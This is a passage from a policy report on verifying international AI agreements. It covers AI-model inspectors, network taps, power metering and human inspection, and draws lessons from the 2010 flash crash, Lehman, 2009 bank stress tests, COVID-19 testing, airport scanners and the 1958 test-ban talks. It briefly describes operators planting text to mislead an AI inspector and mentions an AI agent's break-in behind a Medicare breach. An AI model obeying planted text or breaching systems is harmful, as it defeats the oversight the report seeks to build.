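Power readings cannot show what a model is doing, such as helping to design its own successor or planning a cyberattack. A person could tell by reading the operator's records, but would also learn its secrets. The verifier could instead use an AI model, which would read the confidential files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

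Researchers have built early versions of automated inspectors. Cankaya describes one in which Claude used power, temperature and memory readings to judge whether chips were training or running a model and how large the model was. Another can answer a question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

An answer chosen from four options reveals at most two bits of information, so a thousand questions would reveal no more than 2,000 bits. That is far too little to copy a model but enough for a sentence or two of plain text, which might be all a rival needs to learn a valuable training trick. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the possible answers.

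A bigger problem is that the inspector might be unreliable. An operator could plant text in its files to mislead the inspector, and each side would have to be satisfied that the other had not trained the inspector to favour its own side. If the inspector works inside the sealed room, the two sides can each use their own model and release a verdict only when the models agree. But even models that neither side has biased may disagree on a difficult case, and people then have to settle it.

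### How far has the field got?

Very few people work on this. The Institute for Progress puts the number at "barely 50" worldwide, and calls even that optimistic. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head, Tom Milton, estimates that there are about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. The two headcounts probably cover different groups, since Milton's includes only engineers. He also estimates that technical research on verifying international agreements had cost less than £15 million in total by August 2026, less than a quarter of what UK AISI spends in a year. Milton was asking the British government to invest in the field, so he had a reason to make it look small. Interest in the field is wider than these headcounts suggest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on producing trustworthy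 evidence about AI systems.

Amodo is building a pilot of recomputation on a single rack of H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with a statistical method for checking whether a model produced a given output.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher test. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's own red team will then try to defeat it. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

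That independence matters because a rival state has little reason to trust a verification system that only its makers have tried to break. Lucid Computing admits that its equipment is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation but much less on turning them into a secure system. The review rated physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the computers that do the reruns "not on track". Attack tests of recomputation had not started.

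Two reports from July 2025 reached similar conclusions about how long it would take to make verification work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that countries could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The countries would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre, checked by both sides, for running confidential computations. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but expected that operators could evade the chip-based and external methods until researchers made substantial progress. More than a year later, the Institute for Progress still considered none of the main technologies mature.

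| Method | What it is best at showing | Maturity at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps with recomputation | Declared tasks are what the operator says they are | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, without a sealed room | Prototype, on small models |
| Power metering | Chips are not secretly training | Prototype |
| Secure areas inside chips | An approved model is loaded | In use voluntarily for commercial security; prototype for verification |
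| Limits on connections | Chips cannot join a very large training run | On paper |
| Memory wipes | Nothing secret remains in memory | Prototype |
| AI inspectors | The purpose of the work is allowed | Prototype |
| Whole-laboratory inspection by a rival state | Staff are following the agreed rules | On paper |

### Could human inspectors do it now?

Two AI safety researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think governments do not need to wait for any of this. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the United States and China could send inspectors into each other's AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them and examine the machines. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records.

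The Institute for Progress agrees that a reliable agreement today would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, so it wants better technology to be developed first. It warns that without that technology, governments would be unable to restrict only the most dangerous work, and "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

Choussat and Khoja have a good answer to that warning. An inspector who can see which jobs use the most compute, and ask an engineer what they are for, can enforce quite specific rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised and on which abilities a company may train. For rules like these, an experienced person with full access would probably do better than any of the devices above. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

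Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see, by hacking companies, bribing staff or hiring people who change jobs. That is partly true, but spies usually get only fragments, and with effort, while an inspector with access to all the code and messages would get nearly everything at once. The country with the better models would lose more, and its rival could use the information in a secret project. Governments would also be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to military AI work, but exempting it would leave an obvious place to cheat.

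Neither side has a full solution for hidden sites. Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors audit the few companies that make AI chips and compare the number produced with the number at declared sites. This works better for future chips than for those already sold, especially those smuggled into China. Taps and power meters do not help, because nobody can attach them to a data centre they have not found. Intelligence agencies would have to find it, perhaps with help from insiders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

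The strongest argument for human inspectors is speed, because they need no new equipment and could start work while engineers were still testing the first taps. Governments would still have to agree on access and find people who understand frontier AI, speak the right language and can pass a security check. Choussat and Khoja also understate how hard it is to read a company's logs. OpenAI needed weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and a company working with its government to deceive foreign inspectors could hide far more. But a secret training run that occupies 50,000 chips for two months is much harder to overlook than one agent's break-in.

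If one country refused to admit inspectors, Choussat and Khoja suggest that the other could slow it down with export controls or sabotage. These measures might pressure a government to cooperate, but they would not show whether it was keeping to a limit. Sabotage could also start the kind of conflict that an agreement is meant to prevent.

The secrecy objection mostly does not apply when a government inspects companies in its own country. The Institute for Progress notes that domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, since a company that lies to its regulator risks prosecution. Inspectors would need strict rules on confidentiality and on taking jobs with competitors of the companies they inspected. Inspectors would be a more realistic choice than any of the technical methods for a national regulator that wanted to check within weeks that companies were keeping to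 a pause.

Rival countries could use taps and reruns for routine checks without exposing secrets, and give inspectors wider access only when a rerun failed and the operator could not explain why. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how such an investigation would proceed and end, so that a faulty chip does not cause a diplomatic crisis.

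## What happened when financial regulators lacked the data they needed?

Financial regulators have advantages that most AI regulators lack, including on-site examiners, compulsory records and the power to punish firms that disobey. Even so, in September 2008 and May 2010, they could not see what was happening in markets they were supposed to understand. Some remedies were working within weeks or months, but others took about 14 years.

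### Trading pauses in five weeks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by about 5% in five minutes and then rebounded. More than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60%, and some shares that had cost $30 or more sold for a penny. These figures come from *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets.

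On 10 June, five weeks after this "flash crash", the SEC approved trading pauses for single stocks, which exchanges could start using the next day (SEC, 2010). If a stock's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange would stop trading it for five minutes. Trading in a stock that fell from $40 to $36 in that time would pause long before the price reached a penny, giving buyers time to return.

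The pauses needed little new technology. An exchange already knew the price of every stock it traded, so it only had to calculate the change over five minutes, stop trading and make sure the other exchanges did the same. It did not need to know who was selling or why. The exchanges wrote the rules themselves after the SEC's chair called their leaders to a meeting. Market-wide pauses already existed, but the crash had not triggered any of them.

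The SEC first applied the trading pauses to the large companies in the S&P 500 index, as a six-month pilot, so that the exchanges could adjust the settings. In September the SEC (2010) added the rest of the Russell 1000, a broader index, and some exchange-traded funds. Because a pause could begin only after the price had moved too far, in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). With a 5% band around $40, for example, nobody could trade the stock below $38 or above $42.

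The SEC approved the pauses without knowing what had caused the crash. That was a reasonable risk because each pause lasted five minutes and the measure was easy to change.

### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

To explain the crash, the SEC's economists needed the order books of thousands of stocks. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price, so it would show whether buyers had disappeared before or after prices fell.

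The SEC had many records, but none were suitable. Its "electronic blue sheets", a system for requesting data from brokers, covered only completed trades and gave the date but not the time. The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. An audit trail run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, included orders but left out exchange trading and quotes from market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. When SEC staff combined records from several sources, they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events in the right sequence.

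Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) eventually reconstructed the flash crash of May 6, 2010 using order-book data from four exchanges. The data contained more than 5.3 billion records and covered an estimated 90% of that day's activity. The work took nearly five months. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, had finished a similar analysis of the main S&P 500 futures contract by early July. Its analysis was easier because the contract traded on a single exchange. Together, the two analyses showed that buyers withdrew first from the futures market and then from the stock market.

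### Fourteen years to build one database

On 26 May 2010, two weeks before it approved the pauses, the SEC proposed a better system called a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order in American stocks and options from start to finish.

The database needed four things that the existing records lacked: a code for each customer that was the same at every broker, synchronised clocks, a report of every step in handling an order, and coverage of all markets. Suppose a pension fund asks one broker to sell 100,000 shares. That broker passes half the order to another, and the two brokers split the order among six exchanges. Each firm gives its part its own number. The database has to link all those numbers to show that the parts belong to one order.

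Inaccurate clocks also make it harder to establish the order of events. The SEC's latest proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Even within that limit, if one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, two events up to 100 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order. Trading computers can send thousands of orders in that time.

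| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes the audit trail | 20 days |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule | 2 years |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' plan | 6½ years |
| April 2020 | SEC allows brokers to start reporting in five phases | 10 years |
| July 2024 | Exchanges tell the SEC that the system is complete | 14 years |

The delay was only partly technical. The SEC made the exchanges and FINRA design, build and run the database jointly, although many of them compete with one another. They also had to replace their first contractor in 2019. The SEC originally planned for firms to report in real time and estimated that such a system would cost about $4 billion to build. After objections, it let firms report by 8 am the next trading day, which allowed the exchanges to consider cheaper designs that used existing systems.

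Running costs then rose far above the forecast. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). One reason was that the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year. The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. Further cuts in March 2026 included keeping data for a shorter time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

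Privacy was the other long dispute. Critics feared that hackers or the government would misuse a database of everyone's trades, and in January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names and addresses. Officials can still follow one customer's trades across brokers using a code. To identify the customer, they have to ask the brokers, mostly through the electronic blue sheets that had proved inadequate in 2010.

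In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the costs of the database. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the database itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would still have to report much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. One owner should find it easier to control costs than 29 exchanges and associations, but Congress could then cut the budget in any year.

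The audit trail is a partial exception to the idea that a tool must exist before a crisis to be useful. The SEC used the attention after the crash to start a legal process, and the requirement survived long after that attention faded. But regulators went 14 years without the finished system, and its opponents had time to weaken it.

The SEC introduced a narrower tool sooner, in 2011, when it required anyone who traded at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day to register and receive an identification number. Brokers still needed extra time to adapt their systems. A regulator building compute records could likewise start with the largest owners of chips.

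### Who was exposed to Lehman Brothers?

In 2008 regulators had hardly any records for a large part of the derivatives market, whereas in 2010 they had too many incompatible ones. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. The investment bank Lehman Brothers was a party to more than 900,000 derivative transactions when it went bankrupt on 15 September 2008.

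Most of these were private contracts between two firms, made without an exchange. Neither firm had a general duty to report them, and an American law passed in 2000 had put most such contracts beyond the reach of the SEC and CFTC. Regulators could ask a large bank how much Lehman owed it, but they could not quickly find this out for every fund, insurer and foreign bank, or learn who would be in trouble if one of those failed next.

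Other firms had bet on Lehman's survival, whether or not they dealt with Lehman itself, by selling credit default swaps. The seller of such a swap promises to compensate the buyer if a named company defaults. Some people feared that sellers of swaps on Lehman owed as much as $400 billion. But a firm that has sold $10 billion of protection may also have bought $9.7 billion from others, so it loses only $300 million overall if the others pay.

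The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processes trades for the financial industry, had kept a database of credit default swaps since 2006. In October 2008 it reported that the database contained $72 billion of swaps on Lehman, and sellers eventually paid a net $5.2 billion. The database helped to correct a frightening rumour, although only after several weeks. It could not show who was exposed to Lehman through other kinds of derivatives.

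In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all such contracts to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. Congress put this into American law in 2010, and firms began reporting swaps under the CFTC's rules at the end of 2012.

A repository also needs a reliable way to tell companies apart. Lehman consisted of thousands of legal entities, and a clerk might type any of their names in several ways. The legal entity identifier solves this by giving each entity a unique 20-character code. The international standard appeared in 2012, but the global system for issuing codes was not ready, so the CFTC used interim ones. The system did not start collecting data on parent companies until 2017. Without that data, a regulator could identify two subsidiaries correctly and still not know that they belonged to the same group.

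The early swap data were disappointing because the CFTC had told firms what to report without defining every item precisely. Firms filled in the same field in different ways, and the repositories stored the results in different formats. In March 2013 CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The Whale was a JPMorgan trader whose positions had lost the bank more than $6 billion the year before. The positions were so large that other traders had noticed them. The CFTC adopted stricter common definitions in 2020, and firms had to follow them from December 2022, 14 years after Lehman's collapse.

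AI regulators could avoid some of this work. A cloud provider that must find out who ultimately owns a customer could ask for the customer's legal entity identifier, a code that already exists. The code would make honest customers' records easier to combine, but a smuggler's shell company can also register for one and may lie about its owners. Regulators could also agree on exact definitions for chip counts and test results before they start collecting them, while the forms are still easy to change.

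### How did regulators test 19 banks in ten weeks?

In early 2009 investors did not trust the large American banks, because nobody outside the banks knew how much more they would lose. On 10 February the Treasury announced a stress test, and on 7 May the Federal Reserve (2009) and two other bank regulators published the results for each bank.

The test covered the 19 American bank groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the country's banking system. According to Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the test worked like this:

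1. Regulators described two possible paths for the economy. One was the average forecast, and the other had a deeper recession and a larger fall in house prices.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and earnings on both paths.
3. Examiners looked for missing information and optimistic assumptions, questioned managers and changed the estimates.
4. Regulators ran their own statistical models on data from all the banks, to check that they were treating them alike.
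5. They calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010, and how much more it needed.

Capital is money that can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders are hurt. On the worse path, each bank had to finish with common equity, the shareholders' own stake, worth at least 4% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A broader measure of capital had to reach 6%. For example, if a bank with $1,000 billion in risk-adjusted assets and $50 billion in common equity lost $60 billion, and had $40 billion in earnings and reserves to cover the losses, its equity would fall to $30 billion, or 3%. It would need another $10 billion to reach 4%.

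The regulators estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion more in 2009 and 2010. Ten of them together needed $185 billion in extra capital. They had already covered $110 billion, mostly by raising or arranging capital, which left $75 billion. By November the ten had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009). Nine raised what they needed privately, and the Treasury supplied the rest to the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC.

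More than 150 examiners and analysts did the work, which took about 80 person-weeks per bank. They could finish so quickly because they were adapting an existing system.

| Part of the test | What regulators already had | What they added in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experienced examiners, some based at the banks | Joint teams from three agencies |
| Data | Legal access to confidential records and managers | A standard format for data on home loans |
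| Models | Models used in routine supervision | New and improved models |
| Pass mark | An accepted definition of a well-capitalised bank | A 4% minimum for common equity |
| Powers | Authority over banks' capital | 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out |
| Remedy | A government bailout fund | A promise of capital for any bank that could not raise it |

GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the test had largely met its goals. It also reported that some outsiders thought the worse scenario was too mild, and that some officials said the Federal Reserve had not explained how its assumptions led to its results. The test did not cover some risks, such as a bank running short of cash.

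The banks' losses in 2009 were generally less than half of the two-year estimate. That is reassuring but does not show that the estimates were accurate, because losses rarely fall evenly over two years. No one can separate the test's effect on confidence from that of the government's guarantees and loans. The promise of capital probably mattered a great deal, because without it, publishing the name of a weak bank could have started a run on that bank.

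GAO also reported that the banks' own stress tests before 2009 had not covered their portfolios thoroughly. Examiners could correct for this because they had the banks' data and knew enough to challenge the managers. The nearest equivalent for AI evaluations would be government testers who already work inside a developer and can rerun its tests.

### Which features of finance does AI lack?

A trading pause depends on a stock's price, which everyone can see, and a computer can detect a 10% move immediately. No similar number measures how dangerous an AI model is at a given moment. An automatic pause for AI could still respond to simpler signals, such as a model connecting to a forbidden network, but it would miss dangers that nobody had listed. A stock can also resume trading after five minutes because buyers have had time to return, whereas pausing a dangerous model does not make it safer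 to restart.

Exchanges can undo some financial accidents by cancelling trades, and after the flash crash the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling those made at obviously wrong prices. Nobody can reverse the theft of data or the release of a model's weights, so an AI regulator has more reason to act before the harm occurs.

Both sides of a trade also usually keep a record. If one broker reports sending an order and another has no record of receiving it, a regulator knows something is wrong. When a developer trains a model in its own data centre, no trading partner keeps a matching record, and the electricity supplier's records are only a rough check on what the developer reports. AI incidents that reach someone else's computers are more like trades, because the victim may have logs too.

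The stress tests relied on long experience of how banks lose money. Bernanke could compare the estimated loss rate on loans, 9.1% over two years, with records going back to 1920, and it was higher than any two-year rate in them. Nobody has comparable records of AI models escaping control or helping to make biological weapons.

Banks also had a remedy, extra capital, that worked whether their losses came from mortgages, credit cards or almost anything else, and regulators could say how many dollars a bank needed. A developer whose model fails a safety test may have to retrain it, limit its users or keep it switched off, and may not know beforehand whether any of these will work. Money could pay for the work or compensate victims, but it would not make the model safe.

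## What happened when health and aviation authorities had to build tools in an emergency?

In 2009, bank examiners adapted a system they already ran. In January 2020, health officials needed a test for a new virus, and in November 2001, American aviation officials needed many more baggage scanners than existed.

### The same first case, very different testing

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and authorised their first test kit for emergency use on 4 February. Within weeks, South Korea was far ahead in testing. *Effective Control of COVID-19 in South Korea* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares the two countries' totals for 26 February. The March figures come from a Reuters report published by Dawn, *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), and from Caixin Global (2020).

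| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States | Gap per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 46,127 people | 426 people | About 700 times |
| About 17 March | Over 290,000 people | About 60,000 tests | About 30 times |
| About 20 March | Over 300,000 people | Perhaps 170,000 people | About 11 times |

The American totals are rough, and the jump from 60,000 to 170,000 in three days probably reflects incomplete counting as well as faster testing. But no plausible correction would remove the gap in February, when the virus was spreading in the United States largely undetected.

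### Why the American kit failed

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually develops the first American test for a new disease and sends it to public health laboratories. The test detects the virus using short pieces of DNA that attach to chosen stretches of its genetic material. If traces of viral material contaminate the test's ingredients during manufacturing, a sample without the virus can test positive.

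The CDC gave the job of making its initial COVID-19 test kits to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for making them, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the federal health department. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

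The laboratory also needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so the CDC facility making the kit's ingredients also made the viral material. It normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination. Staff used about four versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped kits before finishing its quality checks on them.

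The CDC began sending kits on 6 February. By 12 February, 26 public laboratories had reported problems with one component, and some later had trouble with another. An official from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical tests, visited the CDC and blamed contamination. The CDC's own investigation, published in December 2021, also found a possible design flaw.

The FDA did not realise how little testing was going on. It assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the kit until the CDC told it on 21 February that only seven were, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). The FDA normally dealt with the developers of tests, not the laboratories using them. The Office also notes that a federal task force on emergency laboratory tests already existed, but COVID-19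 was its first emergency.

Part of the solution needed no new equipment. On 26 February, the FDA let laboratories leave out the test's most troublesome component, after the CDC supplied data showing that the test worked without it. The CDC had been considering such workarounds since 15 February. It began sending replacement kits on 28 February, and its contractors released more than a million tests in the first week of March.

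### The rules that held back other laboratories

A backup would have made the CDC's mistake much less serious, but until 29 February the FDA had authorised no other test.

Since 2004 the FDA has been able to grant emergency use authorisations, which require less evidence than normal approval. A developer must show that a test may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. This procedure was meant to save time, and it did for the CDC, which received its authorisation a day after completing its application.

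The declaration of an emergency, however, made it harder for hospital and university laboratories to use tests they had developed themselves. Dawn reports that these tests faced more scrutiny than in normal times. Many laboratories did not know they could apply for authorisation. On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, replied two days later that false results could harm patients and mislead officials.

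On 29 February, the FDA began allowing laboratories certified for complex testing to use their own tests once they had checked them and notified the agency. The laboratories then had 15 business days to submit an application. Seven had notified the agency within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

In GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), the FDA defends itself by saying that no developer except the CDC had sent it test results from clinical samples until the end of February. Samples were indeed scarce, and of the 226 developers who told the inspector general they had tried to get material for checking their tests, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging. The defence is only partly convincing, though, because laboratories that did not know they could apply had little reason to prepare an application.

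Few laboratories came forward in the first week, which suggests that the rules were not the only obstacle. In early March, the repaired CDC kit probably added more testing capacity than the policy change did. An earlier change might have helped more, because laboratories would have had a reason to look for samples in January.

The new policy also allowed 370 tests to be in use or on sale by September 2021 while their applications waited for FDA review. Officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of these tests grew, but the FDA did not move to phase out the policy until November 2021. GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when such an exemption should begin and end.

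### What South Korea had prepared

South Korea had learned from its own failure in 2015, when an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 186 people there and killed 38. No approved test kit existed, so hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were accurate. According to ProPublica, people went from hospital to hospital looking for a diagnosis, and nearly half of those infected caught the disease in hospitals.

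The government then created an emergency approval procedure for test kits and a standing group of officials and private experts. It also raised its budget for infectious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and about half of that went to research and development, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020).

On 27 January 2020, with four known cases in the country, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's railway station and promised quick approval. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, who work for the country's disease control agency, describe what followed:

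1. On 28 January the agency invited companies to submit kits.
2. On 29 January it published its own test method, so that companies could copy it.
3. The agency and the national society of laboratory doctors compared the kits with that method.
4. On 4 February regulators authorised the first kit, made by the company Kogene.
5. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had trained their staff, passed a proficiency test and started testing.

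South Korea had already practiced most of these steps. It first used the procedure for the Zika virus in 2016, when getting kits approved and private laboratories ready took about 60 days. For COVID-19 it took about 10. Park and colleagues point out that both tests relied on the same technique, so much of the paperwork and training carried over. They expect the process to take longer for a completely unfamiliar pathogen, and say a country without its own manufacturers would also have been much slower.

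Sources disagree on how quickly capacity grew. Park and colleagues link the 47 institutions that started on 7 February to a rise from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* puts capacity at 3,000 tests a day on that date and 15,000 to 20,000 by the end of March. Even by the slower account, South Korea was testing thousands of people a day while most American public laboratories were waiting for a working kit.

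South Korean regulators also accepted weaker evidence, authorising the kits without clinical validation, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*. But the government had compared each kit with its own method and then cross-checked laboratories' early results on patients' samples. Under the American policy of 29 February, laboratories checked their own tests and the government reviewed them later.

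### What else explains the gap?

The United States had adopted such a procedure 16 years earlier, so the procedure alone cannot explain the difference. South Korea used its procedure to recruit many developers at once, while American officials relied on a single developer.

Demand for tests also differed between South Korea and the United States. In mid-February South Korea discovered a large outbreak at a church in Daegu and began testing about 9,000 of its members. The United States had no known cluster of that size, partly because it was testing so few people. The CDC generally limited tests to people who had travelled to an affected area or had contact with a known case. South Korea had used similar limits but began relaxing them in February, when it had enough tests to do so. National health insurance, drive-through clinics and aggressive contact tracing, which used phone and credit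 card records, also helped it test people and act on the results.

General measures of preparedness would not have predicted any of this. A 2019 health security index ranked the United States first of 195 countries and South Korea ninth, as *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19* notes.

Chatham House argues that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. South Korea did create one after MERS, in time for the next emergency. The United States has been slower to act on its own failure. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) found that HHS still had no national testing strategy. In August 2026, HHS told GAO it was finishing a framework and expected to deliver it in December.

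### Vaccines in eleven months

Nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020 either, but researchers had already done much of the difficult work. While studying MERS and related viruses, they had learned how to stabilise the "spike" protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, so that the immune system learns to recognise the right shape. Others had spent decades working on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Once Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, developers could put the new spike's instructions into an existing design.

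The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, about nine weeks after the sequence appeared. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Trials took up most of the time in between. Earlier research could not replace them, because developers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. The US government saved time at the next stage by paying for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

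### A scanner for every checked bag

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set a deadline for using a tool that already existed. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed on 19 November 2001, required explosives screening of all checked bags by 31 December 2002. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had just over 13 months to equip more than 400 airports.

The main tool was a scanner that takes X-ray slices of a bag, much like a hospital CT scanner, to find material with the density of explosives. American airports had fewer than 200 such scanners in 2001. Each cost about $1 million, and many terminals had no room for them without rebuilding.

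The TSA therefore also bought thousands of trace detectors, which analyse a swab that a screener has wiped over the bag. They were much cheaper and smaller than scanners, but much slower. In March 2005 congressional auditors reported that a trace detector could check 36 bags an hour, compared with 180 for a free-standing scanner. An airport with 1,800 bags an hour would need 10 scanners or 50 trace detectors, with staff for each. By then the TSA had installed about 1,200 scanners and 6,000 trace detectors, and had committed about $2.5 billion to buying and installing equipment.

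False alarms added to the work because the scanners also flagged harmless items, such as some foods, and a screener then had to examine the bag. If a scanner working at full speed flagged one bag in five, it would produce 36 alarms an hour, enough to keep one trace detector constantly busy.

Some airports missed the deadline. In November 2002 Congress allowed the TSA to give individual airports up to another year. During that time they could use sniffer dogs, search bags by hand or check that each bag's owner had boarded the plane, though this last check offers no protection against a suicide bomber.

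The rush was also expensive. The TSA put many scanners in airport lobbies, where staff had to carry bags to and from them. It later estimated that building scanners into the conveyor belts at nine airports would save $1.3 billion over seven years. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the TSA had paid Boeing, which installed the equipment, at least $49 million in excess profit.

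Still, most airports were screening every bag for explosives within 13 months, whereas stock market regulators took 14 years to build their database. The deadline worked because the scanners already existed and airports could use a cheaper substitute where they lacked scanners.

### Three causes of delay

| Cause | Where it occurred | What shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The tool did not exist | COVID-19 vaccines | Earlier research on related viruses |
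| The tool existed but could not be scaled up in time | CDC test kits; baggage scanners | Outside manufacturers; slower substitutes |
| Rules blocked its use | American laboratories' own COVID-19 tests | The FDA's change of policy |

A government can change a rule in a day, as the FDA did, but it cannot produce trained staff or working equipment that quickly. Two of these problems delayed American testing at once, so fixing only one would have left part of the delay.

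AI regulators face the same three problems. No adequate test exists for loss of control. Cyber tests exist, but too few people can run them well. Rules could also block testing if an approval procedure for AI models let only one agency do it. If that agency's test didn't work, as the CDC's didn't, officials would have no authorised alternative.

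## What did arms control do when verification was not ready?

A government can buy baggage scanners or approve test kits on its own, but tools for verifying an arms control treaty must also satisfy a rival who expects cheating. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Five years later, they banned every kind of test except underground ones.

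### The 1958 meeting of experts

Radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but the United States wanted a way to check compliance before it signed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first, because it feared inspections would help American spies.

President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the technical questions, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They found it fairly easy to agree on how to detect tests in the air and under water, because these produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that travel long distances. Underground tests were much harder. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American "Rainier" test of 1957.

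*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three competing designs for a monitoring network. The Soviet Union proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The experts did not agree on whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

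### Explosion or earthquake?

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. In 1958, this was the only method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes, but background tremors often hide the first movement. About ten earthquakes a day also produce signals as strong as those from the Rainier nuclear test.

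New American tests in October 1958 made the problem look worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Physicists at the RAND Corporation then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

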